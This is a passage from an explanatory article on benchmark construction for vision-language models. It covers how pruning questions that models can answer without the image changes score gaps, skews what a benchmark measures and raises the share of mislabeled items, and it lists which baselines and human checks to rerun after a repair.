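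Deleting questions at random tests whether the gap widened because the filters removed the right ones. When the researchers deleted a random 54% of the questions, the gap stayed at 12.4 points on average over ten runs, with a standard deviation of 0.6. The gap for Cambrian-S, a video model designed for spatial reasoning, also widened with the filters, from 19.2 points to 26.0, but only to 19.4 with random deletion. The filters didn't use either model's replies, so the result isn't circular in the way B-Clean is.

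The effect was much smaller for five other models, which had done worse without the video to begin with. Their gaps changed by between −0.5 and +2.2 points. On the fine-tuned model's benchmark, the automatic algorithm widened the gap to between 14.1 and 14.7 points when it deleted questions at the same rate within each question type. When it ranked all the multiple-choice questions together and all the numerical ones together, and deleted 19.5%, the gap didn't change.

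The algorithm deleted 100 questions from MMMU, where the stress test had found little to learn. The gap of LLaVA-OneVision-7B rose from 6.7 to 7.5, within the range of 4.6 to 8.8 that 1,000 random deletions produced. This is expected for a benchmark without learnable patterns, but the check is weak because the same model's gap also hardly changed on VSI-Bench-Debiased.

### Side effects of deleting questions

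Pruning changes what a benchmark measures. The filters used to build VSI-Bench-Debiased deleted 85.7% of the medium-difficulty questions about relative direction but only 2.3% of the easy ones, leaving 54 medium questions and 212 easy ones. Brown and colleagues therefore released it as a separate test, not as a replacement for VSI-Bench. Yuan and colleagues applied three filters to 18 benchmarks, which kept 96.0% of ZeroBench, a set of very hard visual puzzles, but only 15.7% of MMMU, which covers university subjects. An average over the remaining questions therefore gives much less weight to university subjects. Designers can reduce this problem by limiting how many questions of each type they delete, or by weighting the types in their original proportions.

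Filtering can also leave questions that are hard only for the models used to filter them, as may have happened with SWAG. The later Hateful Memes sets include extra harmless memes chosen because one model, VisualBERT, misclassified them. VisualBERT therefore scores low on these memes by construction and can't serve as a baseline for them.

Filtering out the questions that blind models solve is more likely to remove a sound question than a mislabeled one, because a blind model can match a wrong answer key only by luck. Suppose 30 of 1,000 questions have wrong keys, and blind models solve 400 of the sound ones. Deleting those 400 raises the share of mislabeled questions from 3% to 5%, and each further round of deletion raises it again.

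Yuan and colleagues deleted guessable questions and those that nearly every model got right with the image, which left 8,831 of the original 23,250. They then used simple rules to flag 5,477 of these as suspicious, for example because no model got the question right or because most replies agreed on an answer other than the key. Five models judged the flagged questions in two rounds, and people reviewed those that at least three of the five judged faulty. The team deleted 1,569 questions, almost 18% of the 8,831, for wrong keys, ambiguity or unreliable scoring. In a comparison of 27 models, the ranking on the final 7,262 questions was nearly the same as on the original set, with a rank correlation of 0.98, although scores fell by 20.3 points on average.

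Several filtered benchmarks could be answered from the image and options without the question. Filtering can cause this without adding any new clue. Suppose that of 100 questions, 40 can be answered from the text alone, 30 from the image and options alone, and 30 need the image, question and options. Deleting the first 40 raises the share answerable without the question from 30% to 50%. Text-only filters also fail to remove shortcuts that need both image and text.

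### What to rerun after a repair

Every repair changes some of the baselines, and the old human score stops applying as soon as the items change.

| Repair | Baselines to rerun first | Human check |
|---|---|---|
| A second image for each question | Question-only, scored by item and by pair | Does the question fit the new image, and do new annotators agree on the answer? |
| Replaced text or pictures | Text-only and image-only | Does the replacement flip the label? |
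| A new training and test split | The same trained model on the test set and on held-out training questions | None, if the questions are unchanged |
| New answer options | Chance, options only, image and options | Is exactly one option right? |
| Deleted questions | Every single-modality baseline, with models that took no part in the filter | Can people answer the questions that remain? |

If a pair of questions is split between the training and test folds, a trained text-only baseline can memorise the answer to the half it saw in training. It may then repeat that answer on the other half and score below chance, or learn that repeated questions have the opposite answer and score far above chance. Keeping both halves of each pair in the same fold prevents this. Brown and colleagues did not rerun their stress test on VSI-Bench-Debiased, but they advise rerunning it, with the questions grouped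 by scene, before releasing any refined version.

Someone who knows the subject needs to check new answer options. Going from four options to ten adds six that could also be correct. An option borrowed from another question can happen to be true as well. For example, if a car changes lanes and then turns, "changes lanes" and "turns" are both correct.

After filtering a dataset, a designer should compare it with a version cut at random by the same proportion, and should measure human performance again on the remaining questions. Suppose people scored 90% on a benchmark of 100 questions because ten were faulty, and a filter deletes 75 sound ones. People can answer only 15 of the remaining 25, or 60%. A designer who still quoted the old 90% would report 30 points of room for improvement that no model could gain by seeing better.
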